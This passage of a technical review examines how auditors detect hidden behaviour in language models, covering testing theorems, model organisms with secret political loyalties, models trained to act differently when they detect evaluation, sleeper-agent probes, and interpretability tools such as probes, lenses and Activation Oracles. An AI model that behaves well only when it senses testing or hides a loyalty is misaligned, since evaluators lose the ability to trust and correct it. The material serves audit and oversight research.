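With γ = 0.8 and ε_R = η = 0.05, this is 11,250 × ln 240, or about 61,700. The evaluator needs that many samples from deployment and the same number from the test distribution.

The trigger rate ε does not appear in this formula, which looks like a decisive advantage over behavioural testing. However, the preprint's definitions allow the white-box evaluator to draw samples from deployment and deny them to the behavioural evaluators. Anyone with deployment samples can run the model on them, score the outputs and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true mean, and it gives

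m ≥ ln(2/η) / (2ε_R²) = ln 40 / 0.005 ≈ 740

About 740 samples are therefore enough for plain behavioural measurement, while 61,700 are enough for the probe method. These figures show that all of the advantage in this theorem comes from the deployment samples and none from the activations. They don't show that probes are 83 times less efficient, because a better proof might lower the larger figure.

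The proof also has problems. Because the probe makes mistakes, the inputs it flags include both triggered and untriggered ones. Srivastava corrects the average losses for this and claims that the corrected values are right on average. The last step of the argument replaces pℓ₁ with ℓ₁, where p is the share of triggered inputs and ℓ₁ is the average loss on them.

Suppose again that 10% of real inputs contain the trigger, each with a loss of 1, and that all other inputs have a loss of 0, so the true risk is 0.1. A probe that is 90% accurate on both kinds flags 18% of the inputs, half of them wrongly. The average loss is 0.5 among flagged inputs and 0.012 among the rest. Srivastava's correction turns these into 0.56 for triggered inputs and −0.05 for untriggered ones, when the true values are 1 and 0. Together they give an estimated risk of 0.012. The error of 0.088 exceeds the tolerance of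 0.05, and more samples would not reduce it.

The uncorrected averages give the right answer if we weight them by how often the probe fires: 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 ≈ 0.1. But this is the average loss over all the inputs, which doesn't depend on the probe.

The proof also estimates the losses from test samples, which it groups by the probe's output, and then applies Hoeffding's inequality as though each group contained all 61,700 samples. At a trigger rate of 1 in 100,000, 61,700 test inputs would contain 0.6 triggered ones on average, too few to show how badly the model behaves when triggered.

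A probe might still save work if reading activations takes fewer resources than judging outputs, or if the harm is hard to recognise in a single reply. But the evaluator would first need triggered examples to measure the probe's sensitivity. Using a probe also would not make the trigger any more likely to appear in ordinary test inputs. Srivastava lists the need for deployment samples among the limitations, and adds that worst-case constructions do not imply that typical models contain such triggers.

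### Aligned models and compliant models

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a more general argument about passing tests:

Premise 1: An evaluator observes a model in only a finite set of interactions.

Premise 2: Models can make their behaviour depend on signs that they are being tested.

The third premise is that two models, one aligned and one merely compliant, could behave identically in every interaction the evaluator observes and differently in others.

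Conclusion: The evaluator cannot tell from behaviour which of the two models is under test.

The argument is valid, but Premise 3 already contains nearly all of the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need Premise 2. The same argument would apply to a pocket calculator, which might get some untested sum wrong. People trust calculators anyway because it would be strange to build one that fails only on untested sums. For language models, the main question is therefore how likely training is to produce the merely compliant model. Premise 2 affects that likelihood because a model that can recognise tests can pass them all by following a simple rule.

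Santos-Grueiro illustrates such a rule with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge during testing, but only half the time in deployment. The robust agent avoids lava everywhere. The conditional agent takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 test episodes, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%.

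Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to print the label REFUSE when its instructions announced an evaluation and COMPLY when they announced deployment. The model chose the right label every time on new prompts when the instructions kept their training wording. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it was right in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label. A tester who paraphrased the instructions would quickly notice that something was wrong with this model. The experiment shows that about 1,500 examples are enough to deliberately train a conditional policy into a model. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a reply to the objection that training favours simpler policies, but it is little evidence of how often conditional policies arise unintentionally.

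The same paper also has a more useful result for behavioural testers. Let I be the information, in nats, that all the model's observations together carry about whether it is in testing or deployment. Then the probability of any given kind of output can differ between testing and deployment by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points. Testers can therefore limit how differently a model behaves in deployment by making tests resemble real use, without looking inside the model. The guarantee is weak for rare harms, because limiting the difference to one in a thousand would require I to be below 0.0000005.

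Santos-Grueiro also suggests adding internal states to the evidence. This would distinguish the two models if their activations differed during the tests, as they might if the compliant one had to check for guardrails before choosing how to behave. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods can reliably detect such a difference.

### What auditors know before they start

How well behavioural testing works also depends on whether the auditor knows where to look. Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* with model organisms based on Qwen-2.5-Instruct in three sizes. When a user expresses extremist views that would benefit a particular politician, these models encourage the user to act on them. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

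The researchers audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of a confession for it to continue. Each technique produced 30 outputs per model, so the percentages below are shares of 150 outputs. The researchers removed false alarms by hand before calculating them.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
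|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and the politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the activating condition and the name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the activating condition did not help without the politician's name. When Lamerton and Roger gave the models new conversations that contained both the extremist views and the right politician, all three sizes showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The auditors could therefore have seen the behaviour by querying the models, but they did not find the right prompts. This is a practical example of Srivastava's rare trigger, except that guessing the politician can greatly improve the odds of finding it.

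The researchers also used Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with the model under test. Given full knowledge, Petri played angry supporters of the politician, and by hand labelling, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of 20 audits per model. But the untrained 1.5B model also gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its audits, because it tended to go along with extreme prompts. An auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as trying the same techniques with different names. For the 7B model, the five techniques drew out the loyalty in 18% of attempts with the right politician's name, compared with 4% to 8% with four other names.

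An auditor could in principle run that comparison for every plausible politician and condition, but 1,000 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 audits of each pair would require two million audits. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force search impractical even for fairly modest lists. Screening the training data worked better in their experiments. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, a language model that rated 100 samples for concern gave seven its highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. The researchers tried no white-box methods on these models, so the zeros in the table are not evidence that reading activations would have found the loyalty.

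## Methods that read activations and the access each one needs

An auditor who obtains a hidden state has to turn its 8,192 numbers into a checkable statement. The methods for doing this return anything from a single score to several paragraphs of text, and they need very different amounts of access. A probe needs only recorded activations, which a developer could send as a file, while a verbaliser usually needs a working copy of the target's weights. Building a tool can take more access than using it, so a developer could build one privately and give an outside auditor only the finished tool and the activations to run it on.

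### Linear probes

A linear probe takes one hidden state h and returns the probability that some property is present, such as that the text is about cats. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

For Llama 3.3 70B, w has 8,192 entries, so the probe has 8,193 numbers including b. To set them, a researcher runs the target on texts with known labels, records the hidden state at one layer for each text, and adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible.

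A simpler recipe sets w to the difference between two averages. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains probes with a model that has only three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on text about cats. Suppose they average (0.2, 0.4, 0.35) on other text (the remaining figures in this example are also invented). Then

w = (0.8, 0, 0.35) − (0.2, 0.4, 0.35) = (0.6, −0.4, 0)

The third neuron gets a weight of zero because it is equally active on both kinds of text. The point halfway between the averages is (0.5, 0.2, 0.35), and its dot product with w is 0.22, so b = −0.22 puts the boundary there. For a new hidden state (0.9, 0.1, 0.7),

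w · h + b = 0.54 − 0.04 + 0 − 0.22 = 0.28

The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.57, barely above even. But the difference of averages sets only the direction of w, and its length is arbitrary. If labelled examples show that states on this side of the boundary are nearly always about cats, the researcher can multiply w and b by 10, which raises the probability to 0.94.

If the researcher used the cat average as w without subtracting the second average, the average cat state would score 0.76, but a state of (0.2, 0.4, 2) from some other text would score higher, at 0.86, because its third number is large. With the subtraction and the factor of 10, the probe gives the state from the other text a probability of only 0.07.

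A probe can be built from labels that don't describe the behaviour it will later detect. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for the sleeper agent that researchers built without using its trigger. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted its average hidden state after the answer "no" from its average after "yes". The probe scored almost perfectly, and they explained that activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The separation may be smaller for a backdoor that nobody planted for an experiment.

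With thousands of weights, a probe can also fit patterns that have nothing to do with the property. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe is right 95% of the time on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity, the gap between the two, is only five percentage points. Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can find properties that a linear probe misses. But Barez and colleagues warn that such a network may itself compute the property from other information in h, so its success does not show that the target had computed it.

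Building a linear probe requires labelled texts and the target's activations on them from one layer. Using the probe requires one hidden state from that layer and a dot product. Neither step requires the target's weights. The target's reply is needed only if the label describes it, as in "this answer is false".

Testing whether the target uses the direction that a probe has found takes more access. In a technique called amnesic probing, a researcher removes the part of h that lies along w,

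h̃ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the target finish its computation. In the toy model, this changes (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) to about (0.32, 0.48, 0.7), whose dot product with w is zero. The researcher has to be able to edit activations and see the resulting outputs.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property that somebody chose to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns recurring patterns in the activations without labels. It converts a hidden state into a list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

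f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over a large collection of hidden states. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises every active feature, so most of the strengths end up at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature.

Astral Codex Ten also has a toy example of this, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". The hidden state (2, 3, 1) equals 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1), so an ideal SAE would return a strength of 2 for cat, 0 for chair and 1 for bread. No single neuron would reveal this, since neuron 2 is active for both cat and bread. In practice, an SAE usually has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, so infinitely many combinations of features could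 produce the same state. The penalty favours combinations that use few features.

The trained SAE returns numbered features without names. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. This guess can be wrong. The same blog reports that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to text with no logical connection to religion, and that different teams' feature maps of the same model disagreed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAEs also have unpredictable gaps in coverage. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the target lacks the concept.

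A sparse autoencoder (SAE), like a linear probe, needs only activations from one layer, though it usually needs many more of them than a probe does. Naming its features also requires the texts that produced those activations. A developer could supply both the activations and the texts without releasing any weights.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The target already contains a component that turns hidden states into words, the unembedding matrix W_U, which it normally applies only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

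lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. The lens outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers generally look at the top few. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model processing "A B C A B", where the lens might rank "C" among the top 20 tokens at layer 6 and first at the last layer. The method requires the unembedding matrix but no labels or training.

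The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and it can return the wrong words when they do not. In the earlier toy vocabulary, the rows of the unembedding are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. Suppose the hidden state at a middle layer is (2, −1), and the remaining layers rotate it 90° anticlockwise to (1, 2). The final logits are then 1, 2 and 3, so the model's top prediction is C. The logit lens applied to (2, −1) gives 2, −1 and 1, which ranks A first.

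The tuned lens corrects for this by passing the hidden state through a learned map, Wₗhₗ + bₗ, which is different for each layer. Researchers train the map so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible, which requires the final probabilities for a large set of texts. In the toy model, the map would learn the quarter-turn. But nothing in this training makes the map preserve the steps that led to the final answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that on prompts where the model works out an intermediate result, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output.

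### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens to correct the coordinates without training a map to predict the answer. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final hidden state changes when the j-th number of the middle one changes slightly. The researchers average this table over 1,000 prompts:

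Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

The average covers every position t in a prompt and every position t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on later words as well as on the next one. The lens then uses the average in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

In the toy model, J is a quarter-turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (2, −1) by J gives (1, 2), and the unembedding then puts C first with a logit of 3 (the toy model has no rescaling step). The match is exact because the toy model's remaining layers apply the same rotation for every prompt. In a real model, their effect varies with the prompt, and J is only an average. Gurnee and colleagues use an average to separate the words a state generally makes the model more likely to produce from how the model uses that state in a particular context.

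Each row of W_U Jₗ is also a direction in the residual stream corresponding to one token. For C in the toy model, this direction is (1, −1), and its dot product with (2, −1) is again 3. Researchers can use a row as a probe for its token without collecting labelled examples.

Building the lens requires gradient access, because a researcher has to run backpropagation from the final layer to the layer of interest. For a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B, the result for each layer would be a table, Jₗ, of about 67 million numbers. Applying the lens then requires only that table, the unembedding and a hidden state. A developer could therefore compute Jₗ and share it without sharing the layers it summarises.

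The lens works best at middle depths, about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 according to Barez and colleagues. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeat the model's next token. In its basic form, the lens returns only single tokens, so the reading "photo" might refer to a photograph or to the first piece of "photoperiodism". Even an accurate list of words can leave out most of what a layer represents. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from a small number of these token directions, usually no more than 25, the directions typically accounted for less than 10% of the variance.

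### Patchscopes and SelfIE

A language model can also produce a longer description of its own hidden state. In early 2024, two groups independently proposed putting the state into a second run of the model, on a prompt that asks about it. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used prompts such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a placeholder token. At an early layer k of the second run, they replace the hidden state at the placeholder's position s with the state under study, which comes from layer ℓ and position i of the first run:

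h̄ₖ,ₛ ← hₗ,ᵢ

The model then generates its answer as usual, one token at a time. In experiments on Llama 2 70B, Chen and colleagues repeated the placeholder five times and made the replacement at layer 3.

The model may keep writing after it has expressed what was in the state. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may have contained only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score, which is its probability with the inserted state minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. In an invented example, "Everest" has a probability of 0.80 with the state and 0.01 without it, so its score is 0.79. The word "tourist" scores only 0.02 (0.30 minus 0.28) because the preceding words already make it likely.

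*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version with five settings: the prompt for the second run, the position and layer where the state goes in, the model that performs the run, and a function that can transform the state first. Several older methods are special cases, including the logit lens, which inserts the state at the last layer and leaves it unchanged. A typical prompt for the second run is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the hidden state replacing the one at the question mark. The examples make the model likely to repeat whatever the state encodes. To find out whether the state identifies a person or a place, researchers can use "Tell me facts about X" instead.

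SelfIE and Patchscopes need no labels or training, and both have done reasonably well against probes. Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on text-based games by asking which of two conditions an object was in. It was right roughly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about half the time for guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples did about as well as SelfIE. Patchscopes did significantly better than probes on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and about as well on five others.

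The second run does not include the original prompt, so any information about that prompt in its output must have come through the inserted state. But the layers that process the state after its insertion can add other facts. If a state identifies France and the second run's prompt asks for the capital, those layers may supply the answer "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the method shows what the model can decode from a state with this further computation. The model may also decode a state incorrectly, because it never received states from other layers at this point during training.

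Either method requires a model that can process the target's hidden states, and the obvious choice is a full copy of the target. The user must be able to replace an activation in that copy and read the copy's output, but does not need gradients. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also inserted states from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B. This avoids needing a second copy of the target, but someone must learn the mapping f from examples of both models' activations.

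### LatentQA and Activation Oracles

Ordinary language models are not trained to read inserted states, so researchers began to train models to do so. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. In one example recounted by Barez and colleagues, the target reads an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. Another language model wrote the instruction, the question and the answer, so the researchers know the right answer. They fine-tune a copy of the target on many such examples until it answers correctly from the activations.

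In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on more varied data. About 64,000 of their million examples are questions about instructions, and 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the other 600,000, the oracle receives activations from a passage and has to predict the words just before or after them. These examples need no labels because the answers are in the passage.

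The oracle is the target model plus an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights. During training, the researchers switch the adapter off to collect activations from the target, then switch it on so that the oracle can answer questions about them. Training took about 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the hidden state h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

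h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). The result would be the same if v were (0, 2), so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size. The method adds v because replacing h with v, as Pan and colleagues did, made the activations at the placeholders grow up to 100,000-fold during training.

One of the tests uses models trained to play Taboo. Each one gives hints about a secret word but never states it, and the word does not appear in its training data. All of them are fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google. A query to the oracle proceeds as follows:

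1. The auditor gives the Taboo model the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?"
2. At half the model's depth, the auditor records the hidden state at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The model has not yet written any of its reply.
3. The auditor writes a prompt for the oracle, consisting of the layer number, a question mark as the placeholder, and "What is the secret word in this text?"
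4. The oracle processes this prompt through its second layer. The auditor's software then adds the recorded state at the placeholder, using the formula above.
5. The oracle runs its remaining layers and writes an answer, such as "tree".

The researchers compare this answer with the word they trained the Taboo model to hide. The oracle was right 21% of the time when it received activations from the whole prompt, and somewhat more often with the single state in step 2. It always gives an answer because Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty. The oracle also learns from the question that there is a secret word to find, so a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

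Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle in this query on activations from the original Gemma, without any from the Taboo models, and then used it unchanged on the fine-tuned versions. An auditor could do the same with a private model that a company had fine-tuned from an open one. The auditor would need the open model's weights to build the oracle, but only activations from the private model. It is unclear how well this would work with heavier fine-tuning, since each of the test models differs from its original in only a few behaviours.

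An auditor with activations from both models can also subtract one set from the other and give the oracle the difference. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, using models fine-tuned to give bad advice in areas such as finance. The subtraction removes much of what the two models share, including the joke, so the oracle's answer mostly reflects what fine-tuning changed.

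### Natural Language Autoencoders

An oracle learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without being given correct descriptions of them. It consists of two models, both started as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns a hidden state h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from z alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together to minimise the average rebuilding error:

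L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Here AR is the reconstructor. The structure resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the list of feature strengths.

The verbaliser receives a prompt for a description, with h in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor, which contains only the layers up to the one that h came from, processes the description. A learned map then turns the reconstructor's hidden state at the last token into an estimate of h. The researchers first scale every h to the same length, so the description, like an oracle's answer, cannot depend on h's original length.

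Training began badly when both models were plain copies, because the verbaliser had never received a hidden state in that form and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore start with a warm-up, in which they cut texts off at random points, have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a model would be thinking about at each cut, and train the verbaliser and the reconstructor on pairs of hidden states and summaries. They then continue without summaries. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each state, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones from which the reconstructor rebuilds h most accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary gradient descent.

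Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Take just two states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.5, 0.5). Always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, the squared error is 0.08, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. The researchers' NLAs usually reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, notes that the descriptions also became more informative as the scores rose.

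A high score does not guarantee a true description, because the training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs without the warm-up produced garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing, and they did not see such a code in their main runs. Readable descriptions still contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme was usually right even when a detail was wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

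The reconstructor also lets a researcher change activations by editing text. The researcher can replace "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description, rebuild a hidden state from each version, and add the difference to the target's own state. In one test on Claude Opus 4.6, this changed the model's rhyme about half the time. Such a test requires write access to the target and access to its output.

NLAs require the most compute of these methods. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. That is more than six times what Karvonen and colleagues needed for an oracle on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, although their H200 processors were somewhat faster. A trained verbaliser also generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every token of a long conversation soon becomes impractical.

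### Reading with the outputs withheld

Every method described here can read a hidden state even if the developer withholds the target's reply. In the Taboo query, for example, the auditor could stop the target before it generated any text. Outputs matter more when researchers build the tools. They need the target's replies to train a probe whose labels describe those replies, and they train a tuned lens on the target's output probabilities. Any causal test also requires outputs.

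It is hard to share a model's activations while completely withholding its outputs. The hidden state after the last layer and the unembedding matrix together give the exact probabilities of the next token, so a logit lens at that layer repeats the model's own last step. Hidden states from within the reply also carry information about the words already written. To avoid revealing the reply, a developer would have to share only activations from earlier layers at positions in the prompt. Even then, a lens might reveal what the model was about to write.

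Withholding the target model's reply from an auditor who has its full weights makes little sense, because anyone with the weights can run the model and read the reply. For Patchscopes, SelfIE and the trained verbalisers, withholding the reply is realistic only if the developer runs the tool and passes on the descriptions, or if the auditor builds the tool from a related open model.

The table shows the access each method needs in its standard form. "Build" marks access needed to make the tool, and "use" marks access needed for each later reading. "Gradients" means gradients through the layers of the target model or a copy of it. Training a linear probe does not involve these.

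| Method | One layer's activations | Many training activations | Unembedding matrix | Full copy of the weights | Gradients | Target's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | use | build, with labels | no | no | no | build, if labels describe replies |
| Sparse autoencoder | use | build | no | no | no | no |
| Logit lens | use | no | use | no | no | no |
| Tuned lens | use | build | build and use | no | no | build |
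| Jacobian lens | use | no, but 1,000 prompts to build | use | no, if the developer supplies gradients | build | no |
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | use | no | included in weights | use | no | no |
| LatentQA and Activation Oracles | use | build, with questions and answers | included in weights | build and use | build | no |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | use | build | included in weights | build and use | build | no |

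## How to tell what activations add to the text

Suppose a target model reads a sentence about France, and a verbaliser that receives its hidden states correctly says that the country's currency is the euro. The correct answer could have come from three sources:

- the input text, which leaves traces in the hidden states
- the target's own knowledge and processing
- the verbaliser's own knowledge

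The verbaliser might have recovered the word "France" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own training. Anyone with the text and an ordinary language model could get the same answer. They would need the target's activations only to find out what the target itself has learned or computed.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information about a model privileged if an observer can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. Under this strict definition, a fact that the target model learned in fine-tuning and states when asked isn't privileged, even though nobody could work it out from the prompt. A text-only control, in which the reader gets the input text but no activations, tests whether a reading needed the target at all, while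 questioning the target tests whether the reading needed white-box access.

### Six tasks that did not need activations

Li and colleagues began with six fact-extraction tasks that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, processed a short text about a subject such as a country, and the verbaliser had to name a related fact such as its currency. One verbaliser was a copy of Llama trained on LatentQA, and the other was Patchscopes. As a control, an ordinary copy of Llama received only the text and the question. A response counted as correct if its first 20 tokens contained the right answer.

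| Fact to name | Text-only control | Trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text reconstructed from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Dish's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
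| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The trained verbaliser did significantly better than the control on both athlete tasks and significantly worse on dishes, and their averages were equal. The control's score may be somewhat too low, because Llama's wordier replies sometimes ran past 20 tokens before giving the answer. The Patchscopes average is less reliable, because it rose to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same queries one after another instead of in parallel, which should have made no difference.

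For the last column, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama then answered from the reconstruction alone. With the activations from every token, the reconstruction was almost word for word, which would explain why the scores match the control. Reconstructions from a single activation were rougher. A smaller model, T5-Base, turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, an ordinary Llama averaged about 0.31 on the six tasks when it answered from T5's reconstructions.

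These results show that a verbaliser could earn its scores by reconstructing the text and answering from that, though they don't prove that verbalisers do so. Researchers call this confound text inversion. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a method. One model reconstructs the text from a single hidden state without being given the question, and a separate model answers from the reconstruction alone. On questions about short passages that Llama 3.1 8B had read, this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for a verbaliser trained on LatentQA and 0.42 for an Activation Oracle. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the model that graded the answers had also supplied the rewards in training. But the result is further evidence that questions about the input mostly measure how well a reader recovers the input.

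### Invented people known only to the target

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned a target on their biographies. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

- In the original version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
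- In the shuffled version, the researchers redistribute the facts, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes zephyrball.

The target then read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", or the same sentence with another name, and the verbaliser had to supply the facts.

In the original version, the verbaliser trained on LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only control. In the shuffled version, the verbaliser's score fell to 3%. When the researchers graded the same kind of reading against the unshuffled countries, the score was 94%. The verbaliser had evidently recovered the name and guessed a country to match, although the target had learned a different one. Without the shuffled version, the 72% score could have been mistaken for a successful reading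 of the target's knowledge.

In the fantasy version, both verbalisers scored zero on all six facts, even though the target had learned them reasonably well. When prompted directly, the target recalled 86% of the countries, 92% of the music genres and 50% of the board games.

One explanation is that the facts were not in the activations. The target doesn't need to recall a country to process "My name is Gravos Brixuna", so it may not have retrieved "Veloria" at that point, in which case no reader could have found it. Li and colleagues tested this with linear probes on a larger set of 200 fantasy people, with at most ten possible values for each fact. The probes averaged about 25% accuracy on people they had not been trained on. Guessing at random among ten values would give 10%, and guessing the most common value might do better, so this is weak evidence that the activations held some of the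 information.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the verbaliser on the fantasy facts and having it read an ordinary Llama that had never encountered them. A verbaliser that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero, but the LatentQA-style verbaliser averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When the target did know the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%. The comparison is loose because this last test used only people held out from the verbaliser's training, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, which don't come from the target either, since the verbaliser had learned the short lists of possible values.

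### Activation Oracles on fine-tuned facts

Karvonen and colleagues got more encouraging results with their Activation Oracles. The original shuffled PersonaQA was not public, so they built their own version with 100 people. In their example, shuffling moves Ahmed Hassan from Egypt to Italy. As in the Taboo test, each oracle had trained only on the original model's activations, and the target was a copy of that model fine-tuned on the biographies. The oracle therefore had no chance to learn the facts itself, and the text "My name is Ahmed Hassan" doesn't contain them.

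For the open-weight models, the fully trained oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% when an untrained copy of the model was the reader. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. In Li and colleagues' shuffled version, the LatentQA-style verbaliser averaged 3.5% and the text-only control about 1%. The two studies used different people and models, so the gap between 3.5% and 14% is only a rough measure of improvement.

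The same paper reports three tests with models that keep secrets. In the Taboo test, the oracle scored 21%, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In the second test, a model had learned the user's gender during fine-tuning but denied knowing it, and the oracle was right 97% of the time.

The third test is weaker evidence for activations because the prompt contains the instruction to be recovered, in encoded form. A model received an extra instruction in base64, a standard way of writing text as apparently random characters. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier white-box method. In the forum discussion of the work by Karvonen and colleagues, a commenter reports that Qwen3-32B can decode these instructions almost perfectly, so a capable text-only control might do at least as well as the oracle.

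Some of what the oracle recovered is not privileged under the strict definition. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tests, but prompting the target model worked better on the third. The strongest black-box technique was to write an opening such as "The secret is..." and let the target model continue.

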